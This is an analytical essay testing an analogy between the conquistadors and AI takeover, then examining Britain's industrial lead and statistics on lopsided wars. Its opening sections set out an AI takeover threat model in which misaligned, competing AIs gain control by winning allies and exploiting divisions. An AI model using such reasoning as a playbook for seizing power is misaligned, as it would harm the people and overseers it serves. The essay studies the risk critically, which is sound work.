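In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk given later in 2020, Kokotajlo says that to gain control, a conqueror has to persuade people to obey him. The conqueror does this by beating rival claimants one at a time and by offering a better Schelling point, a choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to. Each victory brings allies for the next battle.

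In the discussion that followed, a reader compared this process to an epidemic, arguing that once an advantage passes some threshold, the size of the conquest depends less on the advantage than on how many people there are to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed. Another reader asked why nobody had ever conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. One answer was that empires become harder to hold as they grow, because messages have to travel further and the rulers' side loses its unity once its enemies are weak and distant. Another participant estimated that premodern empires seldom grew far beyond 60 million people, and said that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation.

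The Spaniards did all this while fighting one another, and Kokotajlo infers that AIs could also take over while competing fiercely. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* (2024) lists some assumptions behind the analogy with Cortés. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, must fail. Several AIs must be competing, and some of them must expect to grow weaker relative to the others.

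The armies that met at Tenochtitlan were roughly the same size, and Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking one. The first step of Kokotajlo's argument therefore needs correcting, because it compares 500 Spaniards with the entire force of the city they eventually took. The conquest of Mexico is good evidence that a small group can end up in control of a large coalition, but it doesn't show that a small group can defeat a large one alone. Kokotajlo would probably accept this, since he makes the same point about allies in his talk. An explanation of the conquest has to cover why so many people fought on Cortés's side, as well as how the Spaniards fought.

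### Steel, horses, guns and ships

HistoryNet rates Spanish arms as superior in virtually every category, with iron and steel against wood and stone, and cavalry against people who had no horses. After his first post, Kokotajlo read William Prescott's nineteenth-century history of both conquests. Before reading it, he predicted in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* that steel armour would matter most. He later updated that post with his results, ranking horses first, then armour, steel weapons and guns.

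The handguns were slow to reload and had little effect on the outcome. The cannons were useful mainly for knocking down fortifications. Some Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec quilted cloth, which was more comfortable and protected them almost as well. Ships may have mattered more in Mexico, where Cortés's shipbuilder built 13 small warships on the lake around Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo thinks they may have been necessary for the victory. In Peru, ships played no part in the fighting, and guns mattered less than in Mexico.

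By the standards of Europe or Asia, 500 men with swords, a few cannons and 13 horses were a trivial force. But steel, cavalry and pikes had been common there for many centuries, and the Americas had none of them. A Roman army would have had many of the same advantages over the Aztecs if it could have crossed the ocean. In Mexico and Peru, very few people held a very large technological lead, so these cases provide little evidence about what a small lead can do.

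Historians disagree about how far weapons explain European expansion as a whole. Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914, although China, Japan, the Ottomans and South Asia had long been more advanced. In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, he attributes the conquests to gunpowder technology. European rulers fought each other almost constantly, which improved their guns and warships.

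The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. His article *Myths of military revolution* points out that the overseas expeditions lacked the large armies and new tactics that transformed war in Europe. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* supports this view in the case of Spain. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Restall holds that the conquistadors were not professional soldiers and that Spain could not have afforded to send an army to the Americas.

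Hoffman and Sharman disagree partly because they cover different periods. The historian Daniel Headrick, in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), gives the European share of the world's land as 35% in 1800 and 84% in 1914. More than half of the expansion that Hoffman wants to explain came after 1800, when steamships, quinine and modern rifles gave Europeans a much larger lead. Sharman's claim is about the three centuries before that, and his evidence seems stronger for the expeditions of the early 1500s, at least on land.

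### Epidemics

Kokotajlo's critics challenged him most on disease. Native Americans had no immunity to smallpox or measles, and by some estimates their population eventually fell by 90% or more. One critic argued that a state that loses 90% of its people also loses its chain of command and hardly exists any more, so European skill and equipment explain little. Kokotajlo replied that if a small force took over a region 10,000 times its size, and disease had reduced the region's strength by 90%, the force still took over something 1,000 times its size. The two sides disagreed about whether a state that loses 90% of its people loses 90% of its power or nearly all of it.

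In Mexico, the timing supports Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox arrived in 1520 with the Spaniards who came to arrest Cortés, who had already been holding Moctezuma for months. It struck Tenochtitlan late that year and killed the new emperor. As *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* notes, the survivors had to face Cortés under an inexperienced ruler who had not had time to consolidate his authority. But smallpox also killed people in Tlaxcala, including Maxixcatl, one of the rulers who had made the alliance with Cortés. The 90% figure covers several epidemics over many decades. Kokotajlo recalled that the first wave killed about half the population, roughly comparable to the Black Death in Europe, and he doubted that small bands of foreigners had taken over European kingdoms afterwards, though he had not checked.

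Disease probably helped Pizarro more than it helped Cortés. Around 1526 an epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and then his heir, and two of the emperor's other sons went to war over the throne. Without the epidemic, Pizarro might have met a united empire under an established ruler. Hoffman grants that there is evidence that disease aided both conquests, but he rejects the idea that epidemics alone brought down the Aztec and Inca empires.

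Before he read Prescott, Kokotajlo was 80% confident that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without disease. Afterwards he put the chance definitely above 10% and possibly above 50%. He was grading his own predictions, mostly against one book from the 1840s. The 10% threshold was also low. A 20% chance without smallpox would exceed it, but smallpox would still be one of the main reasons Cortés won.

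Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. Keeping it would have weakened his conclusion only slightly, since by his own account wars and rebellions are common enough to give an outsider plenty of openings. He also acknowledged that disease might have helped the Spaniards after their victory, when they broke their treaties with allies whose populations were collapsing.

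### Allies and disputed thrones

Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without local allies, many of whom had their own reasons to fight. The Aztecs had tried to absorb Tlaxcala and took tribute from the peoples they had already conquered. A few hundred foreigners with horses and cannons gave the Aztecs' enemies a chance to win. *Myths of military revolution* gives local support like this and deference to strong states as the two best explanations of European expansion before the Industrial Revolution.

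Balancing, in which states combine against the strongest power near them, helped the Spaniards conquer Mexico, although political scientists usually expect it to prevent conquest. The Tlaxcalans allied with the Spaniards against the Aztec Empire because nothing in their experience suggested that the Spaniards would be the greater danger. The Spaniards later gave Tlaxcala a privileged status but still ruled it.

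The succession war in Peru gave Pizarro a similar opening. Both empires were also centralised enough that a captured emperor could be useful. Atahualpa's generals kept obeying him while the Spaniards held him, which gave Pizarro months of safety. The conquerors then worked through local nobles and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so a few thousand Europeans could draw on the wealth of millions of people.

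One of Kokotajlo's readers objected that this was hardly conquest, because the Spaniards had replaced the top layer of two young and unpopular empires and most of the population did not come under direct Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo answered that the important date is when the locals lost any realistic chance of driving the invaders out. His answer is reasonable, but that date is much easier to identify for Mexico than for Peru, where Manco Inca nearly drove the Spaniards out four years after Pizarro arrived.

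### Experience

Kokotajlo adds experience to the list of causes. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean. Pizarro spoke to Cortés before he set out and copied his strategy of seizing the ruler. The Incas, however, had never heard what had happened to the Aztecs. They let Pizarro pass their forts, came to the meeting unarmed and went on obeying their emperor after he was captured.

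The evidence is less clear for Mexico. Kokotajlo was surprised by how good Aztec intelligence was, since Moctezuma received reports on the Spaniards from the moment they arrived. He concluded that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in military knowledge, because they did not understand what cannons or cavalry could do until they had lost battles to them, and they never mastered using pikes against horses. But he could not decide whether they had also been worse at diplomacy. It is hard to separate skill from equipment, because the Aztecs' worst military mistakes involved weapons and animals they had never seen before.

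### What Albuquerque adds

In the Americas, the Europeans had both a huge technological lead and an epidemic that weakened their opponents, so those two conquests can't show which mattered more. Disease didn't help Albuquerque, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections as Europeans. His opponents also had steel, horses and gunpowder. If disease had been the only cause of European success, he should have failed.

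The Portuguese succeeded in the Indian Ocean, but they won much less than control of a large state. Their ships were sturdy enough to carry heavy guns, and few vessels in the region could match them. That let the Portuguese take ports, supply them by sea and make merchants buy passes to trade. They did not control the Indian interior, and because they never took Aden, goods could still reach the Mediterranean through the Red Sea.

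One critic said that Albuquerque had mostly conquered trading ports, and that successful campaigns are common in history. Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque won despite being heavily outnumbered, and that Malacca was itself a state, with far more people and soldiers than Albuquerque had. Kokotajlo is right about Malacca, but the large land empires drew most of their revenue from farmland and may not have considered a lost port worth a major war. When a reader asked whether these empires had ever used their full strength to retake the ports, Kokotajlo said he would find out.

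Sharman's idea of deference fits this pattern. He says, in a passage quoted by New York Journal of Books, that Europeans accepted the authority of the Asian empires because they knew they had little chance against their much larger forces. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Canton in 1521 and 1522. The Portuguese settled at Macau in the 1550s with Chinese permission and paid rent. HistoryNet judges that only the greatest European captains, with their full armies, could have hoped to win one of the battles that decided who ruled Japan in the same century. StrategyPage, reviewing Sharman's book, says that Europeans built land empires only in the Americas in these three centuries, and thinks that disease was more decisive there than military superiority.

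Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships in Africa too, but malaria and other diseases killed the invaders. Apart from a few places, they held little beyond the coast until the nineteenth century. Kokotajlo regards this as support for his argument, since it means that disease kept Europeans out, rather than the limits of their technology or skill. It also means that a large advantage in weapons wasn't enough when local conditions favoured the defenders.

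### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected to be accused of cherry-picking and responded in his original post. He argued that history has many great conquerors, but Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque came from the same small part of Europe within about 25 years, and dozens of less famous ones followed them. He also said that the conquistadors had few failures to set against their successes. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and the Indian Ocean had no counterpart elsewhere. After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted that he would find a similar case elsewhere at about that time, and he found Albuquerque after about 20 minutes of searching.

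The successful prediction is some evidence that the first two conquests were not flukes. But he was searching for another success, and a search for successes can't reveal how often such expeditions failed. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that there had probably been failed attempts on India. The list of failures is longer than that, and several of the expeditions on it met serious resistance:

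- In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men. The Maya killed about half of them, and he died of his wounds.
- In 1521 Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida. The Calusa drove his party off and wounded him fatally.
- In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida with about 300 men. Four people from the expedition reached Mexico City eight years later.
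- Between 1539 and 1543 Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States. About half of them died, de Soto included, and the survivors left without founding a colony.
- In Chile the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. After a rising that began in 1598 the Spaniards abandoned their towns in the Mapuche heartland, and in 1641 they recognised Mapuche independence there. Chile conquered the territory only in the 1880s.
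- In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with an army of about 20,000. The Moroccans killed or captured nearly all of it in a single day.

This list is a selection too, and a fair count would need to include smaller successes, such as the Spanish conquest of the Muisca in Colombia in 1537–38. But the list does show that Kokotajlo was wrong to say there were few failures. His better defence is that most of the North American parties found no empire to conquer, so they never had Cortés's chance. If so, the cases are evidence about the targets as much as about the attackers. The Mapuche and the Maya had no emperor to seize and no single capital to take. The Mapuche also had time to learn, and were fighting on horseback within a generation or so. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

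De Soto's failed expedition in North America is evidence against the idea that such expeditions failed for lack of experience. He had been one of Pizarro's captains and was present when the Spaniards captured Atahualpa. In North America he had more men than Pizarro had started with, as well as more than 200 horses, and he too took local rulers hostage. Taking hostages got him food and porters for a while, but each chief controlled only a small territory, so capturing one gave him no power over the next.

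Sebastian had some of the same opportunities as Cortés and Pizarro. Morocco was in the middle of a succession dispute, and he brought a deposed sultan who claimed the throne and had his own followers. His army was about 40 times the size of Cortés's landing force. But the Moroccans had cannons, handguns and good cavalry, knew how Europeans fought, and fielded a larger army. Sebastian died in the battle without an heir, and two years later the king of Spain took over Portugal.

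## What did Britain gain by industrialising first?

By the mid-nineteenth century, few peoples outside Europe and North America could still match European arms, as the Moroccans had in 1578. Britain had also begun to industrialise well before the rest of Europe. From the 1760s its manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning, smelted iron with coal, and put steam engines into mines, mills and eventually ships. Belgium began to industrialise by the 1820s, France after 1830 and Germany after 1850. Britain therefore led for several decades in technologies that transformed whole economies, so it is a closer precedent for an economic lead in AI than the conquistadors are.

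### How large was the lead?

Most estimates go back to two economic historians, Paul Bairoch and Angus Maddison. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reproduces Bairoch's 1982 index of industrial output per person, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100. The shares of world manufacturing below come from Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*, and historians usually credit them to Bairoch too. Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) estimates gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces.

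| Year | Britain's share of world manufacturing | Industrial output per person (Britain in 1900 = 100) | Britain's share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | – | – | 2.9% |
| 1750 | 1.9% | 10 | – |
| 1800 | 4.3% | 16 | – |
| 1820 | – | – | 5.2% |
| 1830 | – | 25 | – |
| 1860 | 19.9% | 64 | – |
| 1870 | – | – | 9.0% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 87 | – |
| 1900 | 18.5% | 100 | – |
| 1913 | – | 115 | 8.2% |

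In 1860, Britain stood at 64 on Bairoch's index, the United States at 21, France at 20, Germany at 15, China at 4 and India at 3.

Britain's share of world manufacturing around 1870 was more than twice its share of world GDP. GDP also includes farming, and most people in the world were farmers. Before mechanisation, a country's output depended mainly on how many people it could feed, as *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* explains, so China and India together produced about half the world's GDP until the early nineteenth century. Machines made British spinners and ironworkers far more productive, but they didn't reduce what Chinese rice farmers added to China's GDP.

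Britain's lead was larger still in modern industry. Bensimon (2023), in *Artisans Abroad*, reports that in 1860 Britain had 2% of the world's people and 40 to 45% of its modern industrial capacity. It burned five times as much coal and other fuel as Prussia and six times as much as France. By comparison, Britain had 9% of the world's output and 20% of its manufacturing at about the same time. Modern industry built the steamships and guns, but a large army also needs men, food and taxes, where Britain's advantage was much smaller.

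The early figures are shaky. Maddison complained that Bairoch's source notes were often cryptic and cited unpublished "personal estimates", and he advised particular caution about Asia. Their figures also conflict. Bairoch gives Britain 1.9% of world manufacturing in 1750, while Maddison gives it 2.9% of world GDP in 1700. Together these imply that Britain, shortly before it industrialised, did less manufacturing relative to the size of its economy than the average country, which is hard to believe. Either Bairoch put Asian manufacturing too high or Maddison put Asian GDP too low. The disagreement matters much less for the later nineteenth century, when Britain's lead was at its height.

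### China

The First Opium War (1839–42) is the clearest case of Britain using industrial weapons against a large state that had none. In 1839 a Chinese commissioner, Lin Zexu, confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium belonging to British merchants at Canton. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

The British force had 37 ships and about 19,000 men, of whom roughly 5,000 were British soldiers, 7,000 were Indian soldiers and the rest were sailors. China had about 222,000 troops, but these were spread over several provinces and never fought as one army. The British lost 87 men in combat and many more to disease, while about 3,100 Chinese soldiers died.

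The most famous British ship was the *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer launched in 1839. It had two 60-horsepower engines and two heavy guns, and it needed only six feet of water. In March 1841 a small squadron that included the *Nemesis* went up a shallow channel between Macao and Canton that the Chinese had thought no foreign ship could use. In three days the squadron captured six forts and 105 guns and destroyed nine junks, and its only casualties were three wounded men.

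Steam was only part of the reason Britain won the war. Most of the fleet was still under sail, in ships much like those of 1805. In February 1841 twelve ships and about a thousand men captured the main forts guarding the river to Canton. The attackers had five men wounded. Broadsides from sailing warships did most of the damage, and a British fleet of 1805 could probably have done the same. The final campaign would have been much harder without steam, because in the summer of 1842 steamers towed the warships up the Yangtze against the current. The British took Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, and cut the main grain route to Beijing. The Chinese government gave in when the fleet anchored off Nanjing in August.

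The Treaty of Nanjing gave Britain:

- the island of Hong Kong;
- the right to trade and live in five ports, including Canton and Shanghai;
- 21 million silver dollars, partly to pay for the destroyed opium;
- an agreed tariff, and an end to the monopoly of the licensed Chinese merchants at Canton;
- correspondence between British and Chinese officials as equals.

The treaty did not legalise opium, although a dispute over opium had started the war. The emperor kept his throne, his army and his power to tax. In the terms used earlier, this was a limited gain, and Britain had to fight again for more. In the Second Opium War (1856–60), British and French troops occupied Beijing. China then legalised opium and gave Britain the Kowloon peninsula. Russia, which had not fought, gained Outer Manchuria, by far the largest territory China lost in either war.

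Britain left the Qing dynasty in place even when British troops were in Beijing. Ruling some 400 million people directly would have been very expensive, and British merchants mainly wanted customers. A surviving Chinese government could also collect taxes and pay indemnities. Britain never tried to conquer China, so it is difficult to say whether it could have.

British military superiority also depended on access by water. In January 1842, a few months before the fleet reached Nanjing, Afghan fighters destroyed a British army of about 4,500 soldiers as it retreated from Kabul, hundreds of miles from any river a gunboat could have used.

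### India

India was Britain's greatest conquest, and the British conquered most of it with pre-industrial weapons. At Plassey in June 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company, a trading company with its own army, defeated the ruler of Bengal. Clive had about 3,000 men, about two-thirds of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000. He had also made a secret agreement with one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, who held his troops back during the battle and became the new ruler. The battle took place about seven years before James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, one of the first important cotton machines.

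In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and the revenue paid for more soldiers. The Company defeated Mysore in 1799 and broke the Maratha states by 1818, and by then no power in India could challenge it. It first took a steamship into battle in 1824, in Burma. Steam may have helped it conquer Sind and the Punjab in the 1840s, but it already dominated the subcontinent.

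South Asia also had the economic lead over Britain in 1750. It produced 24.5% of the world's manufactures, by Bairoch's figures, against Britain's 1.9%. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, give similar numbers for India, about 25% of world industrial output in 1750 and 2% in 1900. Most of this decline came after the conquest, so the decline can't explain the conquest. One possible cause of the decline they consider is the political fragmentation of the eighteenth century, which also helps explain why the Company could fight one Indian state at a time, usually with others as allies.

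The conquest therefore looks more like Cortés's than like the Opium War. The Company had well-drilled infantry, good credit and control of the sea, but its opponents also had muskets and cannons, and some of them hired European officers. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian, and in 1857 they outnumbered its British soldiers by about five to one.

Industry did help Britain keep India. When many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the telegraph, steamships and newer rifles helped Britain put the rebellion down. British industry was also growing fast during the wars in India of 1799 to 1818, and some of the new wealth presumably paid for them. But about 300 million of the roughly 400 million people in the British Empire in 1913 lived in India, so most of the empire's population shouldn't be counted as proof of what an industrial lead can win.

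### The European powers

No European rival could defeat Britain's navy after 1805, but Britain could not control what happened on the continent. Nelson destroyed the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar in October 1805. Over the next two years Napoleon beat Austria, Prussia and Russia on land. Britain spent about £66 million on subsidies to its allies between 1793 and 1815, and it needed Russian, Austrian and Prussian armies to defeat Napoleon. It then negotiated the peace with the other victors.

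Britain was still one of several great powers when its industrial lead was close to its peak. In the Crimean War of 1853–56 it fought Russia, whose industrial output per person in 1860 was an eighth of Britain's. France supplied most of the allied troops. The allies won, and Britain's main gain was a peace treaty that banned Russian warships from the Black Sea. Russia announced 14 years later, in 1870, that it would no longer obey the ban, and Britain and the other powers accepted this the following year.

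In 1863 the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, told Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark might not be fighting Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria attacked Denmark in February 1864. Britain had more than four times Germany's industrial output per person, but its army was small and France would not join in. The cabinet decided not to fight, and Denmark lost the duchies of Schleswig and Holstein. Prussia then defeated Austria and France and united Germany by 1871. Britain stayed out of both wars.

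These were peer rivals with large conscript armies, and no British government wanted to rule them. The Danish crisis is still informative, because Britain wanted only to stop two of Denmark's neighbours from taking a province, and it failed.

### The cable network

Undersea telegraph cables also gave Britain a way to put pressure on other states without conquering them. In 1900 British companies owned more than half of the world's undersea cables. The "All-Red Line", named after the colour of British territory on maps, connected the empire through stations on British soil.

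In a blog essay comparing the cables with access to AI, Reddy explains how the network gave Britain power. Cables were expensive, and a network became more useful as more places joined it, so everyone had a reason to use the largest one. Britain also controlled what cables needed, such as landing rights, relay stations and repair ships. It could favour or obstruct other countries through routing, prices and censorship, without openly threatening them.

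In August 1914, within hours of declaring war, Britain cut Germany's cables. Germany then had to send overseas messages by routes where the British could read or block them. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. His telegram went over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, where codebreakers read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

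Reddy thinks this kind of power lasts only until substitutes become cheap and good enough, and names radio and rival cables as the substitutes that ended Britain's. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, British censors held up foreign telegrams to southern Africa, which prompted France and Germany to hurry to lay cables of their own. When Britain cut the German cables in 1914, it relied on its navy as much as on its share of the network, and Germany fought on for four years. Reddy gives no example of Britain using the cables in peacetime to make a great power change its policy. The cables were very useful for spying and war, but there is little evidence that they gave Britain control over anyone.

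### How the machines got out

British governments tried to keep the new technology at home. In 1719 Parliament banned recruiting skilled workers for jobs abroad, after the financier John Law took 200 to 300 people, including wives and apprentices, to France. From 1750 a series of laws banned the export of tools and machinery. The ban grew to cover any machine, engine or tool used in the cotton, steel or iron industries, as well as models and plans, according to an official notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper.

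A British artisan who emigrated could lose his nationality and property, and a recruiter faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Some recruiters went on trial. Yet about a thousand British artisans and manufacturers moved to France between 1710 and 1800, according to research by the historian J. R. Harris that Bensimon cites. One of them, John Holker, brought workers and machinery from Lancashire to Rouen, advised the French government for over 25 years and received a noble title for it. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for the United States. He had memorised how the machines worked and soon built some in Rhode Island.

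Bensimon describes several reasons why the laws leaked:

- Officials at a port couldn't tell a skilled mechanic from a labourer. About 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812.
- Smugglers could take a machine apart and hide it among other goods. An informer reported in 1822 that fishermen were carrying machinery to the continent from Rye, on the south coast.
- Artisans who had left feared prosecution if they came home, so the law kept them abroad. A parliamentary committee of 1824 heard evidence of this, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.
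- Foreign tariffs encouraged manufacturers to move. In about 1816 three Nottingham lacemakers smuggled a machine to Calais, where they could sell lace without paying the French duty of 30% or more.
- British interests conflicted. Textile manufacturers wanted to keep machines from foreign competitors, while the firms that built machines wanted to sell them.

Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, after the committee called it "unjust and impolitic", but kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. Mechanics were therefore free to go abroad and build the machines whose export was still restricted. Joseph Hume, the member of Parliament who led the campaign against both bans, said it would be wiser to export the machines and keep the mechanics. Exporters could still apply for licences, and made 2,098 applications between 1825 and 1843. The Board of Trade refused only about 10%, though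 it was stricter about Europe and the United States. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) concludes that the policy became increasingly self-contradictory and impossible to enforce.

One French ironworks shows how quickly a long lead could disappear. Bensimon estimates that British iron technology was about 35 years ahead of French in 1817, when the engineer Georges Dufaud visited the Cyfarthfa works in south Wales, the largest in Britain. The owners, the Crawshay family, showed him each stage of production. When George Crawshay later visited Dufaud's works in France, he found iron much like his own and told Dufaud that he had stolen it from the Crawshays. Crawshay married Dufaud's daughter the next year. From 1819 Dufaud built a modern works at Fourchambault and brought over about fifty British workers. By the mid-1840s the firm was the fifth-largest iron producer in France.

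The laws may have slowed the spread of some machines, but they were probably not the main thing holding other countries back. Britain was still far ahead when the last ban ended in 1843, and its share of world manufacturing kept rising until about 1880. Its competitors also needed coal, capital and a trained workforce, which took decades to build up.

### When the United States and Germany overtook Britain

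The answer depends on the measure.

| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing, 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Share of world manufacturing, 1900 | 18.5% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Industrial output per person, 1900 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
| Industrial output per person, 1913 | 115 | 126 | 85 |
| Share of world GDP, 1870 | 9.0% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Share of world GDP, 1913 | 8.2% | 18.9% | 8.7% |

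The American economy passed Britain's in total output soon after 1870, in manufacturing between 1880 and 1900, and in industrial output per person between 1900 and 1913. Germany passed Britain in total output by 1913 but still produced much less per person. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* give a different series for manufacturing, in which Britain's share of the world total fell from 31.8% in 1870 to 14.0% in 1913, when Germany had 15.7% and the United States 35.8%.

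American factories may have been ahead much earlier. Maddison reports the economic historian Stephen Broadberry's finding that American manufacturing was more productive than British manufacturing by the mid-nineteenth century. But most Americans still worked on farms, so the country's industrial output per person remained low.

On most of these measures Britain was ahead of every other industrial country for about a century, but it didn't pull away very fast. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that British output per person grew 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, slightly more than doubling over the period. He argues that Britain rose mainly because it had few periods of decline. Growth was slow enough that other countries had generations to copy what worked.

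### One leader or a group of leaders?

Britain's history suggests that even a long industrial lead does not bring control of the world. At its peak Britain took ports and concessions from China, but it failed to protect Denmark and had to let Russia's navy back into the Black Sea.

But Britain's share of world manufacturing rose between 1830 and 1880 even though it was losing ground to other industrial countries. Bensimon cites figures showing that Britain's share of the combined output of Britain, France, Germany and the United States fell from 45% in 1825–34 to 35% in 1875–84. All four were growing at the expense of Asia. Europe and the United States made about 86% of the world's manufactures by 1900, up from 23% in 1750. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's land under European control rose from 35% to 84%, by Headrick's figures. On this view, the industrial countries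 together gained control of most of the world, but they prevented each other from controlling all of it alone.

The places that stayed independent mostly support this view. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina and kept its independence partly because neither empire wanted the other to have it. Several powers held ports and privileges in China, and none would have let another take the whole country. Elsewhere, the weaker side acquired the technology. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan, which American warships had forced to open its ports in 1854, built its own industry and beat Russia in 1905.

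The 84% figure overstates what industry achieved. It includes former colonies such as the United States and Argentina, which no European government controlled by 1914, and much of India, which Britain conquered before steamships came into use. The industrial countries also never acted as a single power. They agreed on rules for claiming African territory at Berlin in 1884–85, but Britain and France came close to war over the Sudan in 1898, and in 1914 most of them went to war with one another.

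Rivalry between the industrial countries made little difference to the peoples they conquered, and most of Africa lost its independence within about thirty years. But it matters a great deal for the argument about AI, which depends on there being a single leader. Britain came closest to that position in about 1830, when its industrial output per person was twice that of France and nearly three times that of Germany, and it still banned the export of machinery. Even then, it had a smaller army than France and made no attempt to dominate the continent.

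## How often have stronger sides won wars or succeeded with threats?

Political scientists have listed every war or threat of a certain kind over a long period and counted the results, to avoid relying on famous cases such as the conquistadors, the gunboats and the atomic monopoly. Most of these lists measure strength by size, such as the number of soldiers or the military budget, so they test economic leads better than technological ones.

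### Wars between unequal opponents

The best-known count of lopsided wars comes from Arreguin-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*. He multiplied each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the stronger side's result, since large powers usually have commitments elsewhere. If the ratio was still at least five to one, he included the war. He notes that another scholar, T. V. Paul, had treated a ratio of only two to one as asymmetric. Arreguin-Toft's stricter rule left 197 wars between 1800 and 1998, and the strong side won about 71% of them. Its record got worse in every half-century:

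| Period | Wars won by the strong side |
|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 88% |
| 1850–99 | 80% |
| 1900–49 | 65% |
| 1950–98 | 45% |

Arreguin-Toft argues that strategy explains the results. When both sides fought conventionally, or when the strong side answered guerrillas with brutality against civilians, the strong side won 76% of the time. When the two sides used different approaches, most often because guerrillas refused to meet a conventional army in open battle, the weak side won 63% of the time.

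The decline may also reflect a change in who was fighting and why. Many of the weak sides in the nineteenth century were peoples whom Europeans were conquering for the first time. After 1950 the strong side was often a colonial or foreign power facing rebels with outside support, and it could withdraw if the war became too expensive. The measure of strength would also, oddly, make Qing China much the stronger side in the First Opium War, because in 1839 it had about 15 times Britain's population and a larger army.

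Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) comes closer to measuring technology. They collected 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments usually beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. They attribute the decline mainly to motor vehicles. Earlier armies marched on foot and got much of their food from villages, so they learned who the rebels were. Mechanised troops bring their own supplies and have less contact with villagers, so they learn less. Lyall and Wilson measured mechanisation by the number of soldiers per vehicle and found that more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Foreign occupiers and governments whose opponents had outside support were also more likely to lose.

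Their main difficulty is that armies mechanised after the First World War, just as nationalism was spreading through the colonies, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. They also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003–04, which avoids this problem but is only one comparison. If they are right, a technology that helps an army win battles can make it worse at governing the people it has beaten.

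In *Networks of Domination* (2014), Paul MacDonald compares British colonial campaigns in India, South Africa and Nigeria, and argues that superior weapons mattered less to Britain's victories than its ability to recruit local collaborators and exploit divisions among local elites. Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala and Clive's agreement with Mir Jafar fit this pattern. MacDonald's comparison can't give a success rate, because it covers only a few campaigns, all in regions that eventually came under British rule.

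Size predicts the winner even less reliably when the opponents are more evenly matched. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) tested the usual measures of strength, including national output, population and troop numbers, against the results of twentieth-century wars, and found that they predicted the winner barely more often than a coin toss would. Biddle thinks this is because the measures leave out how armies use their forces. Since 1914, firepower has been so lethal that troops survive only if they disperse, use cover and coordinate infantry with artillery and tanks, which many armies never learn to do.

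*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) examined military disputes between states since 1816. The standard measure of relative power, which compares two states' shares of the world's military and industrial resources, was barely better than random guessing at predicting who prevailed. A machine-learning model trained on the same underlying figures made predictions that were about ten times better. Material resources therefore help predict who will win, but most of that information is lost when they are reduced to a single ratio. Most of these disputes were minor and ended in stalemate, so they are weak evidence about all-out wars.

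### Winning battles and keeping control

All these datasets rely on a date when a war ended and someone had won, but a side can gain control much later or lose it after that date.

On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman in the Sudan, General Herbert Kitchener led about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against about 50,000 men of the Mahdist state, an Islamic government that had driven out the Egyptians in the 1880s. Kitchener had artillery, machine guns and river gunboats. His army killed around 11,000 Mahdists in a morning and lost 48 men. Britain gained control of only this one opponent, but it then ran the Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956.

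The same Mahdists had wiped out an Egyptian army of about 10,000 in 1883, although it had a British commander, modern rifles and artillery. Kitchener did better partly because he took more than two years over his campaign and built a railway across the desert to supply it.

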